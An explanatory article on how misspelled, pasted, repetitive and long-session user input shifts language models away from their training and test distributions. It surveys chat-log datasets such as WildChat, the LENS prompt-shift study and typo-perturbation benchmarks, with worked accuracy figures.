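# Messy, repetitive and low-effort user input as a source of distribution shift in language models

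## What is messy input, and why does it count as distribution shift?

Messy input is harmless text that users send to a language model and that is misspelled, garbled, incomplete, repetitive or part of a very long session. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in a model's training or tests and the inputs it receives in use. Messy input counts as distribution shift because the test questions developers use to compare models are mostly short, complete and correctly spelled. Such a shift can reduce a model's accuracy, but it does not always do so.

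A single session can contain several kinds of messy input. Suppose the owner of a clothes shop opens a chatbot in the morning and types "can u rwite a discription for this jaket". She pastes in the supplier's web page, which includes "Accept all cookies", menu headings and half a line of HTML along with the fabric details. Then she sends the same message ten times, changing only the name of the garment. One reply is too long, so she types "try again" without saying what was wrong. By late afternoon the conversation has some forty messages.

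Messy input does not include deliberate attacks, meaning text written to make a model break its rules, even when that text is garbled or repetitive.

### How an assistant is made, and what it reads

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The resulting base model only continues text, so after a question it may produce an answer or more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. The second stage, post-training, tunes the base model to act as an assistant. Developers train it on curated dialogues with good replies, teach it to favour better replies over worse ones, and often reward it for answers that pass an automatic check.

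Most companies publish little about either stage. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. In *Olmo 3*, its researchers Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and recipe for a family of models. They started from 252.6 billion documents in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and stripped out HTML artifacts. They then filtered out pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols, were highly repetitive, contained stock spam phrases or had no English text, which cut the pool by 84.6%. Of the remaining documents, 67% were exact copies, which they also removed. Later passes removed near-copies and long repeated passages such as headers and footers, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

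This cleaning is meant to remove text like the shop owner's cookie banner, and a page that repeated one message ten times might well have failed the repetition filter. But none of the filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe checks for misspellings like hers. They did score pages for quality afterwards and gave the best ones more weight in training, so badly written pages may have counted for less.

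How a model reads a conversation matters as much as how developers train it. A turn is one message, from the user or from the model. The context is all the text available to the model when it writes its next reply, including its own earlier replies. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude, the input at each turn consists of the whole previous conversation plus the new message, and the reply then becomes part of the next input. At the fortieth message, the context therefore still includes "jaket", the ten copies of the template, and the overlong reply directly above the words "try again".

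Older text doesn't always stay in the context. Some Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, but a chat application may drop the oldest text to make room. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page about a feature for long conversations, describes replacing older content with a summary instead. This is done partly to save space and partly because, in long conversations, models "struggle to maintain focus across the full history".

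### Expected error under two distributions

A distribution here describes how often each kind of input appears and which replies would be right for it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, defines the term as a difference between the training and test distributions. Its test sets represent real use. Chatbot tests can differ from real use, so it helps to specify which distribution we mean each time.

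Let $f$ be the model, $x$ an input and $y$ a correct answer to it. Let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be 1 if the model gets the answer wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The expected error under a distribution $P$ is the average of this quantity over inputs drawn from $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x), y)\,]$$

If $P_{\text{train}}$ and $P_{\text{use}}$ differ, then $R_{P_{\text{train}}}(f)$ and $R_{P_{\text{use}}}(f)$ can differ as well. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) explains that training makes the error small on $P_{\text{train}}$ but includes nothing that does the same for $P_{\text{use}}$. The shift need not increase the error, since a model that has learned what "jaket" means makes no more errors on it than on "jacket".

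The misspelled jacket request is an example of covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs but not in the distribution of correct answers for a given input. The request looks unusual, but the right reply is the same as if it had been spelled correctly.

"Try again" has no settled right reply on its own, because the right reply depends on what came before. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of studies on how language systems cope with unfamiliar data, has a comparable example: "it doesn't run" is bad news in a review of software and good news in a review of mascara. The remedy there is to add the missing information to the input, for instance by stating the kind of product. For a chatbot, the earlier conversation supplies that information. Once $x$ stands for the whole conversation and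 not just the last message, "try again" usually has a sensible reply, and the shift is in the input rather than in which reply is right. A test that presents such messages without their history therefore tests something different.

Now for some invented numbers. Suppose a model answers 90% of clean prompts correctly and 70% of messy ones, and that 30% of the prompts in use are messy. Koh and colleagues write a distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, each domain being a group of similar inputs. With two domains, clean and messy, and a messy share $q$, accuracy in use is

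$$(1-q)\times 90\% + q\times 70\% = 0.7\times 90\% + 0.3\times 70\% = 84\%$$

The model would score 90% on a test made up only of clean prompts, six points above its average across all prompts. That gap equals the messy share of prompts multiplied by the 20-point difference between clean and messy scores, so researchers need to measure both to know how much mess matters. Even a large effect would barely change the average if the input that causes it is rare.

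In this example, the model gets 16 of every 100 prompts wrong, and nine of those errors come from the 30 messy prompts. A person who always types in a hurry therefore gets a model that is right 70% of the time, even though its overall accuracy is 84%. For this reason, Koh and colleagues often judge a model by its worst group. In one of their datasets, a model that classified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

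People who write messily may also ask about different or harder things, in which case a 20-point difference between real users' messy and clean prompts would not all be due to the mess. Experimenters avoid this problem by adding typos to clean prompts themselves, but that makes it less certain that the messy prompts resemble what people actually type.

### Training data, test data and use

Discussions of messy input often conflate two gaps. The input a model receives in use can differ from its training data, which affects how well the model performs, and from its test data, which affects whether anyone finds out how well it performs.

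In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) study how far the prompts that reach a deployed model differ from the prompts in its tuning data. Using real chatbot conversations, they tuned 81 small models on prompts from one period, one group of users or one region. Each model then answered prompts from a different period, group or region, as did a counterpart tuned on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. A judge model preferred the counterpart's reply in 73% of comparisons on average.

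That figure is the share of head-to-head contests that one small model lost to another, not a fall in accuracy. The prompts also differed in subject and purpose, so the result shows that a training gap can matter, but not how much of the loss untidy writing caused. The losses did not track the measured distance between the sets of prompts very well. By the study's preferred measure, user groups differed from one another far less than regions did, yet models lost about equally often in both cases.

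Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, argue that clean, unchanging benchmarks (sets of test items with a scoring rule) can overestimate a model because they lack the typos and rewordings of real questions. But a test can differ from use even when the wording is identical. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same items from nine benchmarks to seven systems through the API (the programming interface that testers normally use) and through the chat page that ordinary users see. Accuracy through the API was 3.4 percentage points higher on average, and changing the settings that the API exposes did not reliably close the difference.

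Companies do not generally reveal which version of a model runs on their chat page, so part of that difference may come from comparing two slightly different models. Even so, the published score describes something other than the product the user sees. Wang and colleagues divide the realism of a test into the content of the input, the task, and the setting of the exchange. Typos are part of the content, which their experiment held fixed. They also started a new chat for every item, so neither side of the comparison includes hours of earlier conversation like the shop owner's.

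Prompts from real users do not close the test gap by themselves either. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) gives the example of WildBench, a benchmark built from over a million logs of real chats. It includes conversations with five turns of history but scores only a single reply, so it misses problems that develop over the course of a conversation. The selection of prompts also matters. Chatbot Arena, where people put their own questions to pairs of models, scored above zero on four of the eight aspects in that paper's audit. Arena-Hard, a filtered set of Chatbot Arena's prompts, scored above zero on one.

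Either gap can exist without the other. Suppose developers train a model on millions of misspelled questions but test it only on clean ones. The model may handle misspellings well, but the test would not measure this. If the training data had also lacked misspellings and the model failed on them, the test score could be exactly the same. A model that scores 90% on clean prompts could score 90% on messy ones, or 70%. Including a kind of input in the training data also doesn't guarantee that the model will handle it well. Koh and colleagues point out that a domain can be present in training at a very low frequency, and a model may have seen too little of it to learn from.

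### Whether "overlooked" is the right word

It is tempting to conclude that developers have overlooked messy input. There are good reasons to doubt it.

Base models are trained on a lot of misspelled text, because the web is full of it. The *Olmo 3* models, for example, trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, before any of the later stages. Post-training also includes conversations with real users. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces one of the *Olmo 3* tuning mixes, in which 302,406 of about 2.1 million examples come from WildChat, a public set of ChatGPT conversations. Commercial developers have far more such data. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default.

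Tests on noisy text also predate ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* includes studies from 2017 and 2018 that took translation systems trained on standard text and tested them on noisy writing from an internet platform.

But developers filter user conversations before training on them. For their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues removed post-training examples with "excessive repetition". They also removed or reduced WildChat topics they thought irrelevant, including "excessive basic greetings", and found in informal checks that this improved the model's behavior. This was probably sensible, but it also moved the tuning data a little further from what people send. The privacy policies show that a company may train on chats, but they don't specify how many it uses or what remains after filtering.

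*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* uses the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume a difference between training and test data without checking it, often because the researchers could not see the training data. Calling the shop owner's messages out of distribution for a commercial chatbot assumes a shift in this sense, and calling them familiar has no better basis. Either claim needs evidence, and the answer may well be different for a misspelled word than for a conversation in its eighth hour.

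## What do ordinary users send, and how far is it from the training data?

The companies that run chatbots have the fullest record of what people send and keep most of it private, so outside researchers rely on a few public collections. WildChat is one of the largest, but its collection method limits what anyone can learn from it.

### Who is in the public records

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where programmers share AI demos. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors needed no account but had to agree in two steps to the collection and publication of their conversations. The first release covers April 2023 to the end of April 2024 and has 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

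About 22% of the data came from the United States, 16% from Russia and 10% from China, and a little over half is in English. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 62% of opening requests were for help with writing and 7% were about code. Zhao and colleagues suspect most of their users have some connection to IT, since few other people visit Hugging Face. They also think anonymity attracted conversations that people would avoid on a site with accounts. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

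WildChat conversations are short, averaging about two and a half exchanges, where an exchange is one user message and its reply. About 59% stop after the first exchange. Only 3.7% go past ten, as the shop owner's forty-message day would. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random to predict how often newer OpenAI models misbehave. About 67% of their sample had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

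The other large public dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, contains a million conversations from April to August 2023, collected from Chatbot Arena and the demonstration page of a model called Vicuna. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes them as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models. This differs from ordinary use, where someone needs a task done, such as writing a product description.

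Each of the newer collections is skewed in its own way. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat-4.8M, an extended release that runs to July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) assembles 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, dating from December 2022 to February 2026. The contributors are online micro-workers who were paid to share their histories. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) samples 1,000 prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users of five chatbots had chosen to share. In the 2025 sample, 583 prompts came mid-conversation and relied on earlier messages.

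OpenAI and Anthropic have also published studies of their own traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) groups these with research that classifies users' purposes, subjects and language, a task that does not require counting misspellings.

Hicke and Tomlinson provide the best check on whether WildChat represents ordinary people. They compared WildChat-4.8M with conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's consumer chatbot, from April to September 2024. Simple fact lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot tasks over those months, and from 32% to 17% of WildChat tasks over a longer period. Even among infrequent users of each service, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations and 5.1% of Copilot conversations, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. In both purpose and subject, WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users.

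Those heavy Copilot users also wrote longer sentences than occasional users, starting with their first conversations. If the same holds for other chatbots, WildChat probably contains too few of the short, offhand requests that occasional users send. Over their time in the study, Copilot users' messages became only 6–10% more complex, measured by sentence length. Hicke and Tomlinson did not look at spelling, but their results give little reason to expect hasty typists to become more careful with practice.

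### How often each kind of mess occurs

Repetitive input has been measured better than messy or low-effort input. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations in the set began with exactly the same 500 characters. The 774 templates they found accounted for 39% of the roughly 3.2 million WildChat-4.8M conversations they started from. The second most common template appears in 145,547 conversations, or 4.55%. In it, the user tells the chatbot to act as a prompt generator for Midjourney, an image-making program, and to turn each concept the user supplies into a detailed description.

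Much of this repetition may come from programs rather than people typing. The most common template, with 200,698 conversations, sets up a character called Zexy to chat in a group for an online game. Other templates are for translating recipes or sorting job advertisements. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in intense bursts after September 2024, and Hicke and Tomlinson think that programs were using the free chatbot as if it were an API. The exception is the template for Midjourney prompts, which *WildVis* (2024), a paper on a tool for browsing chat logs, had already identified as a distinct cluster.

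A program that sends the same template thousands of times is still part of a developer's traffic. But counting how many conversations share an opening doesn't show how often one person repeats a message within a single conversation, as the shop owner did.

The frequency of typos is much harder to measure. The closest estimate comes from *PromptSet* (2024), a collection of prompts that programmers had stored in their code. A spelling checker flagged nearly 28,000 possible errors, and the researchers removed those that looked like names or code, which left 16,989. They checked 200 of these by hand and found that only 33–40% were real mistakes. If that share holds for the rest, about one prompt in eight contains a typo. Programmers presumably reread text that goes into software, so chat messages may well contain more.

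Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, ran a grammar checker on 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Real users' error rate was three to five times that of GPT-4o-mini or Gemma 3 playing the user. But in one version of the experiment, GPT-5.2 in the same role had a slightly higher error rate than real people. Either it was imitating human mistakes or the checker flags many things that aren't mistakes. Nobody appears to have published the share of chat messages that contain a typo.

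The frequency of pasted text is unknown too, because chat logs do not record which words the user typed. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) searched WildChat-4.8M and LMSYS-Chat-1M for first messages that seemed to combine pasted material with the user's own words. Their automatic screen found 20,348 likely cases. Two people checked the same random 100 of these, and one accepted 94 and the other 93. Such messages do occur, but the count omits any that the screen missed, and Panthi and colleagues do not offer it as an estimate of how common pasting is.

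User messages in WildChat average 296 tokens, with a standard deviation above 1,600, compared with an average of 70 tokens in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A small number of very long messages must be pulling the WildChat average up. These were probably pasted, since few people type thousands of words into a chat box.

Zhao and colleagues observed in user logs that prompts are often not explicit enough to resolve in one reply. One complete prompt was "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". They also noticed people switching language or subject partway through, but did not count how often any of this happened.

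Session length varies widely by source. In *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023), 27.7% of 87,957 conversations ended within one exchange, less than half WildChat's share. Hicke and Tomlinson's daily samples of Copilot traffic average between four and five messages per conversation, counting both user and chatbot messages. *Mitigating the Carbon Footprint of Chatbots as Consumers* (2025) examines the logs of one chatbot in which most conversations ended after 15 to 20 interactions, with occasional pauses of several days.

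With those pauses, a conversation can span a week but involve little interaction. Researchers could use WildChat's timestamps to estimate how many sessions involve hours of continuous work, but no one appears to have published an estimate.

Researchers also tidy these records before they analyse them:

- *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes one template that appeared in 81,196 WildChat conversations. Its researchers removed near-duplicates because they "do not represent natural user interaction", which left 384,336 conversations.
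- For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers kept at most five prompts from any group with the same first 100 characters.
- The team behind *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of requests for stories, dropped prompts of fewer than 20 words.
- *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) leaves out inputs too ambiguous to categorise, along with conversations that the model refused at once, generally because the input was invalid.

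Each choice made sense for its purpose, but a finding about "real conversations" may be based on data from which the greetings, fragments and repeats had already been removed.

### Measuring the distance between sets of prompts

Zhao and colleagues roughly compared the real prompts in WildChat with the public tuning sets of the time. One of those sets, Alpaca, contains 52,002 requests written by a model, which average 20 tokens and have no follow-up messages. They tuned a small Llama 2 model on each of several collections and measured how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The model tuned on WildChat predicted the prompts in Open Assistant and ShareGPT better than any model except the one tuned on the set being predicted. Real prompts seem to cover much of what is in curated collections, and a good deal that those collections lack.

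Seegmiller and Preum went further with their framework, which they call LENS. They took the first message and reply from the English conversations in WildChat's first release and discarded repeated prompts, which left about 479,000 pairs. They divided these in three ways:

- **Time:** 12 equal parts in date order, which they call months.
- **User group:** eight groups, according to how early an internet address first appeared and how many prompts it sent per day.
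- **Region:** nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

A setting combines training prompts from one source with test prompts from another. For example, a model might learn from early users who wrote rarely and then answer late users who wrote often. There are 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for regions.

To measure the distance in each setting, Seegmiller and Preum compared 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts. The measure that best separated shifted sets from random ones was MAUVE. The model first converts every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together. MAUVE divides this space into cells and records what share of each set falls into each cell. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two resulting distributions, it forms mixtures of them,

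$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q, \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

and calculates how far $P$ and $Q$ each diverge from the mixture as $\lambda$ varies. The area under the resulting curve is the score. Two identical sets score 1, and two sets with almost nothing in common score close to 0.

A second measure, the $\Delta$-score, depends on how typical a prompt is of the training set. Let $D(x,P)$ be that typicality, $X$ a random training prompt and $Y$ a random test prompt. Then

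$$\Delta(P,Q) = \Pr[\,D(X,P) \le D(Y,P)\,].$$

If the sets are alike, $Y$ is as likely as $X$ to be more typical, so the score is 0.5. The score falls as the test prompts become less typical. A third measure, BLEU, counts shared sequences of words.

The fourth is perplexity, which is high when text is hard for a model to predict. Unlike the other three measures, it was about the same for time and user groups as for randomly chosen sets of prompts, and slightly lower for user groups. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining covers so much text that a new group's prompts are hardly any harder to predict. That fits with the large amount of untidy web text in base models' training data.

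### What the 73% measures

Seegmiller and Preum compared each tuned model with an "oracle", which had the same base model and amount of tuning data but was tuned on prompts from the test source. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. They repeated this across 192 settings and three base models, for a total of 57,600 comparisons.

The figure of 4.68 million training prompts similarly counts prompts repeatedly. It adds up the 5,000 or 10,000 prompts in each setting for every base model, all drawn from the same pool of 479,000 pairs. The 81 models come from tuning each of the three base models separately on 27 different training sets.

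The model with shifted training data lost 73% of these comparisons on average, but that figure hides a large difference between the three kinds of shift:

| Kind of shift | Settings | MAUVE (1 = same) | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random sets of prompts | – | 0.96 | – | – | – |

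A model tuned on older data did only slightly worse than one tuned on newer data, but a model tuned on data from a different group or region almost never beat its counterpart. The distance between the prompts doesn't fully explain this difference. Prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, yet a model tuned on the Tokyo prompts and tested on the California ones lost 77% of its comparisons.

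The oracle's design probably explains part of it. In the time settings, the oracle trains on every month up to and including the test month, so much of its data comes from the same period as the other model's. If the other model trains on months 0 to 3 and the oracle on months 0 to 7, they share half of the oracle's months. For groups and regions, the two training sets come from entirely separate sources.

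Templates may also affect the win rates. Discarding repeated prompts removes exact copies but leaves variants of a template. One of the study's examples, from frequent users, begins "give me a response to" and then inserts a different message each time. An oracle tuned on that group could have been trained on dozens of near-copies of a test prompt, each with a model answer. As a baseline, two models tuned on random samples of the same prompts should win about equally often. Seegmiller and Preum measured distances for random samples but did not report win rates for them, so it's hard to know how much of an 88-to-1 result comes from the shift itself.

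### Small models, frontier assistants, and mess

The three base models were Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Doubling the size of the Qwen model did not help, as it lost 88% of the user-group comparisons at the smaller size and 89% at the larger. This is some evidence that larger models are still affected by the shift, though both Qwen models are small by current standards.

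The models' tuning differs from commercial practice more than their size does. Each model learned from a few thousand prompts from one source, in a single pass, by imitating the replies of OpenAI's models. A frontier developer can tune on conversations from every region and every kind of user. Seegmiller and Preum did not test mixtures of sources, and they write that the problem is most prevalent for smaller models with a dedicated user base, such as those in customer service or medical dialogue. A hospital that tunes a small model on one clinic's questions and then offers it to another clinic has good reason to worry. The results are weak evidence about general assistants. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat roughly predicts recent models' failure rates, which suggests that two or three years of change in prompts does not necessarily change a general assistant's behavior much.

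The study also doesn't isolate messy writing. Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts, chosen to show each shift most starkly. The pairs mostly differ in what people wanted and how elaborately they asked for it. Later prompts tended to be longer and have more instructions about format, as in the Midjourney template. Frequent users relied on templates, while occasional users asked about a wider range of things. Regional differences were partly cultural and partly linguistic, and one Paris prompt was in French despite the filter for English. A few examples are untidy, such as "I don't suggest, your words is under arest! ha-ha."

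## How much do typos and garbled text change the answers?

To isolate the effect of bad spelling, researchers take a test question with a known answer and add typos that don't change its meaning, a kind of controlled change called a perturbation. For example, "A shop has 48 jackets and sells a quarter of them. How many are left?" might become "A shpo has 48 jackets adn sells a quatrer of them. How many are lfet?" The answer to both is 36. Researchers check that the typos haven't changed the question, as turning 48 into 84 would, and then compare the model's scores on the two versions.

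Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, write the comparison as an average over matched pairs. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the model answers the clean version of question $i$ correctly and 0 if not, and let $\tilde{Y}_i$ be the same for the damaged version. With $N$ questions, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde{Y}_i - Y_i\right)$$

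A result of −0.05 means that the damaged text lowered accuracy by five percentage points. But some answers change even without typos. When Hu and colleagues gave their models the same clean questions twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong because of small numerical differences in how the computers processed each batch. These flips tend to cancel out in an average, but because of them, a single changed answer is poor evidence that a typo mattered.

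### Brittlebench

Romanou and colleagues applied four kinds of perturbation to six multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They damaged words, with typos, stray spaces, and split, merged or missing words. They padded prompts with spaces, quotation marks or blank lines at both ends. They added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and they had GPT-4o reword the questions. Eight models took the main tests. The table gives results for six of them, in percentage points:

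| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks at both ends | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −1.9 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −0.8 | −4.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | −9.3 | −21.6 | +3.2 |

The study's headline figure, a fall of up to about 21%, is the bottom entry in the quotation marks column and comes from added punctuation, not misspellings. With five quotation marks at each end of the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell to 21.9%, which is no better than guessing. The marks may have kept the model from giving its answer in a form the scorer could process, rather than from understanding the question.

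Typos lowered every model's score by four to ten points, and the commercial models were not clearly less affected than the open ones. But GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so its drop was probably larger than most users would have seen. The typos were also dense, with each word having a 50% chance of getting one.

A single perturbation also changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases (the two commercial models were not part of this comparison). A swap between two neighbours is enough to count as a change, and the clean scores of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B were less than two points apart. Typos changed the ranking moderately. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical, averaged 0.82 between the clean and misspelled tests. With six models, one swap of neighbours gives 0.94 and three such swaps give 0.83.

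Romanou and colleagues also worked out how much of the variation in scores comes from wording. Let $D$ be the question, $P$ the version of it that the model sees, and $Y$ whether the answer is right. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

The first term is large when some questions are reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard. The second is large when the model gets a question right in one version and wrong in another. The second term made up roughly half the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

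Wording can account for half of the variance in correctness even when it affects the answers to only a few questions. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in every version and the other ten right in half of the versions, its average accuracy is 95%. The total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the wording term is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 53% of it. The share is this large because a model that is nearly always right has little other variance. The estimates are also upper bounds, because each prompt ran only once and any answer that would have changed on a second try counts as an effect of wording.

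### Which tasks suffer most

Multiple-choice tests may hide some of the damage from typos, since the right answer is among the options. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of task using MulTypo, a program that imitates slips on a physical keyboard. MulTypo picks words at random, favouring longer ones, and then picks a position in the word, favouring later letters. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts a letter, drops one, or swaps two adjacent letters typed with different hands. It doesn't change numbers. A typo rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words.

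The study covered 18 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, in 12 languages. The five tasks were deciding whether one sentence follows from another, reading comprehension, general knowledge, school mathematics and translation. At a 10% typo rate, the tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their clean score, depending on family and size. In the Gemma and OLMo families, the largest models lost a smaller share of their score than the smallest.

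Scores fell least on sentence inference, where the Qwen models barely changed at the 10% rate. They fell most on mathematics, from about 40% to about 27% for the Qwen models at the 70% rate and from about 48% to 33% for the tuned Gemma models at the 40% rate. A misread word in a sentence comparison may not matter if the other words point to the same answer, but one misread relation in an arithmetic problem can make every later step wrong.

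English was among the least affected languages. At the 10% rate, the Gemma models' average in English rose slightly, from 56.4 to 57.5, while their average in Russian fell from 57.3 to 50.5. The Qwen models lost more than a sixth of their score in Bengali. Most of the other studies here used only English, so they may understate the problem for people who write in other languages.

Each model had a base version and a tuned version. Post-training raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more resistant to typos. In many cases the tuned version lost at least as many points as the base model, partly because it started with a higher score and had more points to lose. Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect that tuning relies too heavily on clean prompts.

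In programming tasks, the effect of typos depends heavily on whether they fall in the code or in the description around it. On one programming test, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 37.2% to 0.9% when Romanou and colleagues damaged words in the prompt. The model had copied the damage into its program, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the program would not run. On the same test, Hu and colleagues damaged only the plain-English description and left the code intact. The five open models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, lost at most 2.5 points. This second test matches the case of a programmer who misspells a request but pastes working code.

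The number of typos also matters, but accuracy doesn't fall in proportion to it. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of words were damaged, then fell, with a loss of 30 to 40 points on school mathematics when every word had an error. Putting three errors in each of a fifth of the words did about twice as much harm as putting one error in each of half the words. A word with one error, such as "discription", is easy to recover from its context, but a word with three wrong letters may be impossible to recover, along with any information the question needed from it.

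### Typos combined with second-language errors

Real messages often have several faults at once. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined MulTypo with a rule-based program that rewrites English the way speakers of eight other languages might write it, for example by dropping articles or changing the word order. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models.

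On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% on clean text, 95.5% at the 10% typo rate and 91.0% at the 70% rate. The second-language rewriting alone lowered the score more, to 87.4% in the French-style version and 71.7% in the Arabic-style one. GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these typo studies but is about a year old, so current models may lose more or less accuracy than it did.

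To see whether the two kinds of damage compound each other, they compared the combined loss with the sum of the separate losses:

$$\delta = (\Delta_{\text{ESL}} + \Delta_{\text{typo}}) - \Delta_{\text{combined}}$$

Here each $\Delta$ is a loss in points, so a negative $\delta$ means the combination is worse than the sum. GPT-5.2 lost 25.1 points with Arabic-style text and 5.8 points with the 70% typo rate, which add up to 30.9. With both, it lost 32.2. Across all models and settings on GSM8K, $\delta$ averaged close to zero, so the two losses roughly add up. On the open-ended tests, the pattern varied by model.

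Some of GPT-5.2's 25-point loss may come from rewritten questions that no longer had the same answer. Members of the research team compared samples of the altered prompts with the originals and judged that only 60% to 73% of the sampled second-language versions, depending on the language, kept both the meaning and the key information. The models also had to reply within 100 tokens, which left little room to work through a confusing problem.

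The same check passed 88% of prompts at the 10% typo rate and 63% at the 70% rate. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 of their perturbed questions, and it found that all but five kept the information needed for the answer. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts 94% of the time on a smaller sample. The two sets of typos are unlikely to differ that much. Liu, Yang and colleagues probably applied a stricter standard than answering requires, since GPT-5.2 still solved 91% of the mathematics problems at the 70% typo rate. But the 63% pass rate is an average over six benchmarks, and the mathematics problems may have lost less information than the rest.

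How a test scores replies can matter as much as the typos. At the 70% rate, GPT-5.2 fell from 78.4% to 52.9% on IFEval, which uses automatic checks to see whether a reply obeys explicit instructions. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge model compares the reply with a reference reply, its score fell from 92.2% to 91.4%. A typo in a required keyword can make an otherwise good reply fail an automatic check. Most opening requests in the WildChat sample were for help with writing, so the AlpacaFarm result may be closer to what the shop owner would notice when she asks for a "discription". However, the judge matched human preferences in only 72% of the comparisons the team checked.

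### How far artificial typos resemble real ones

MulTypo's typos look more natural than random ones. Zhao, Liu and colleagues showed people 15 English sentences with typos added by MulTypo and 15 with typos added by a simpler program that ignores keyboard layout. On average, the raters judged ten of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with fewer than five of the others. In Arabic, MulTypo did no better than the simpler program.

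They also compared MulTypo's errors with real ones taken from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, using a small Gemma model. At the 10% rate, the model scored 53.8% on mathematics with MulTypo's errors, 53.3% with the Wikipedia errors and 46.9% with random-letter errors that ignore keyboard layout. At the 70% rate, the scores were 38.8%, 16.4% and 12.0%. Random letters seem to overstate the harm of light typing errors, and MulTypo may understate the harm of heavy ones. Some of the Wikipedia errors also replace one word with another, which would change a question's meaning as well as its spelling.

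All of these programs imitate a physical keyboard, so none of the keyboard tests reproduces the errors people make on phones. Phone users hit different wrong keys, and autocorrect may turn a slip into a correctly spelled but wrong word.

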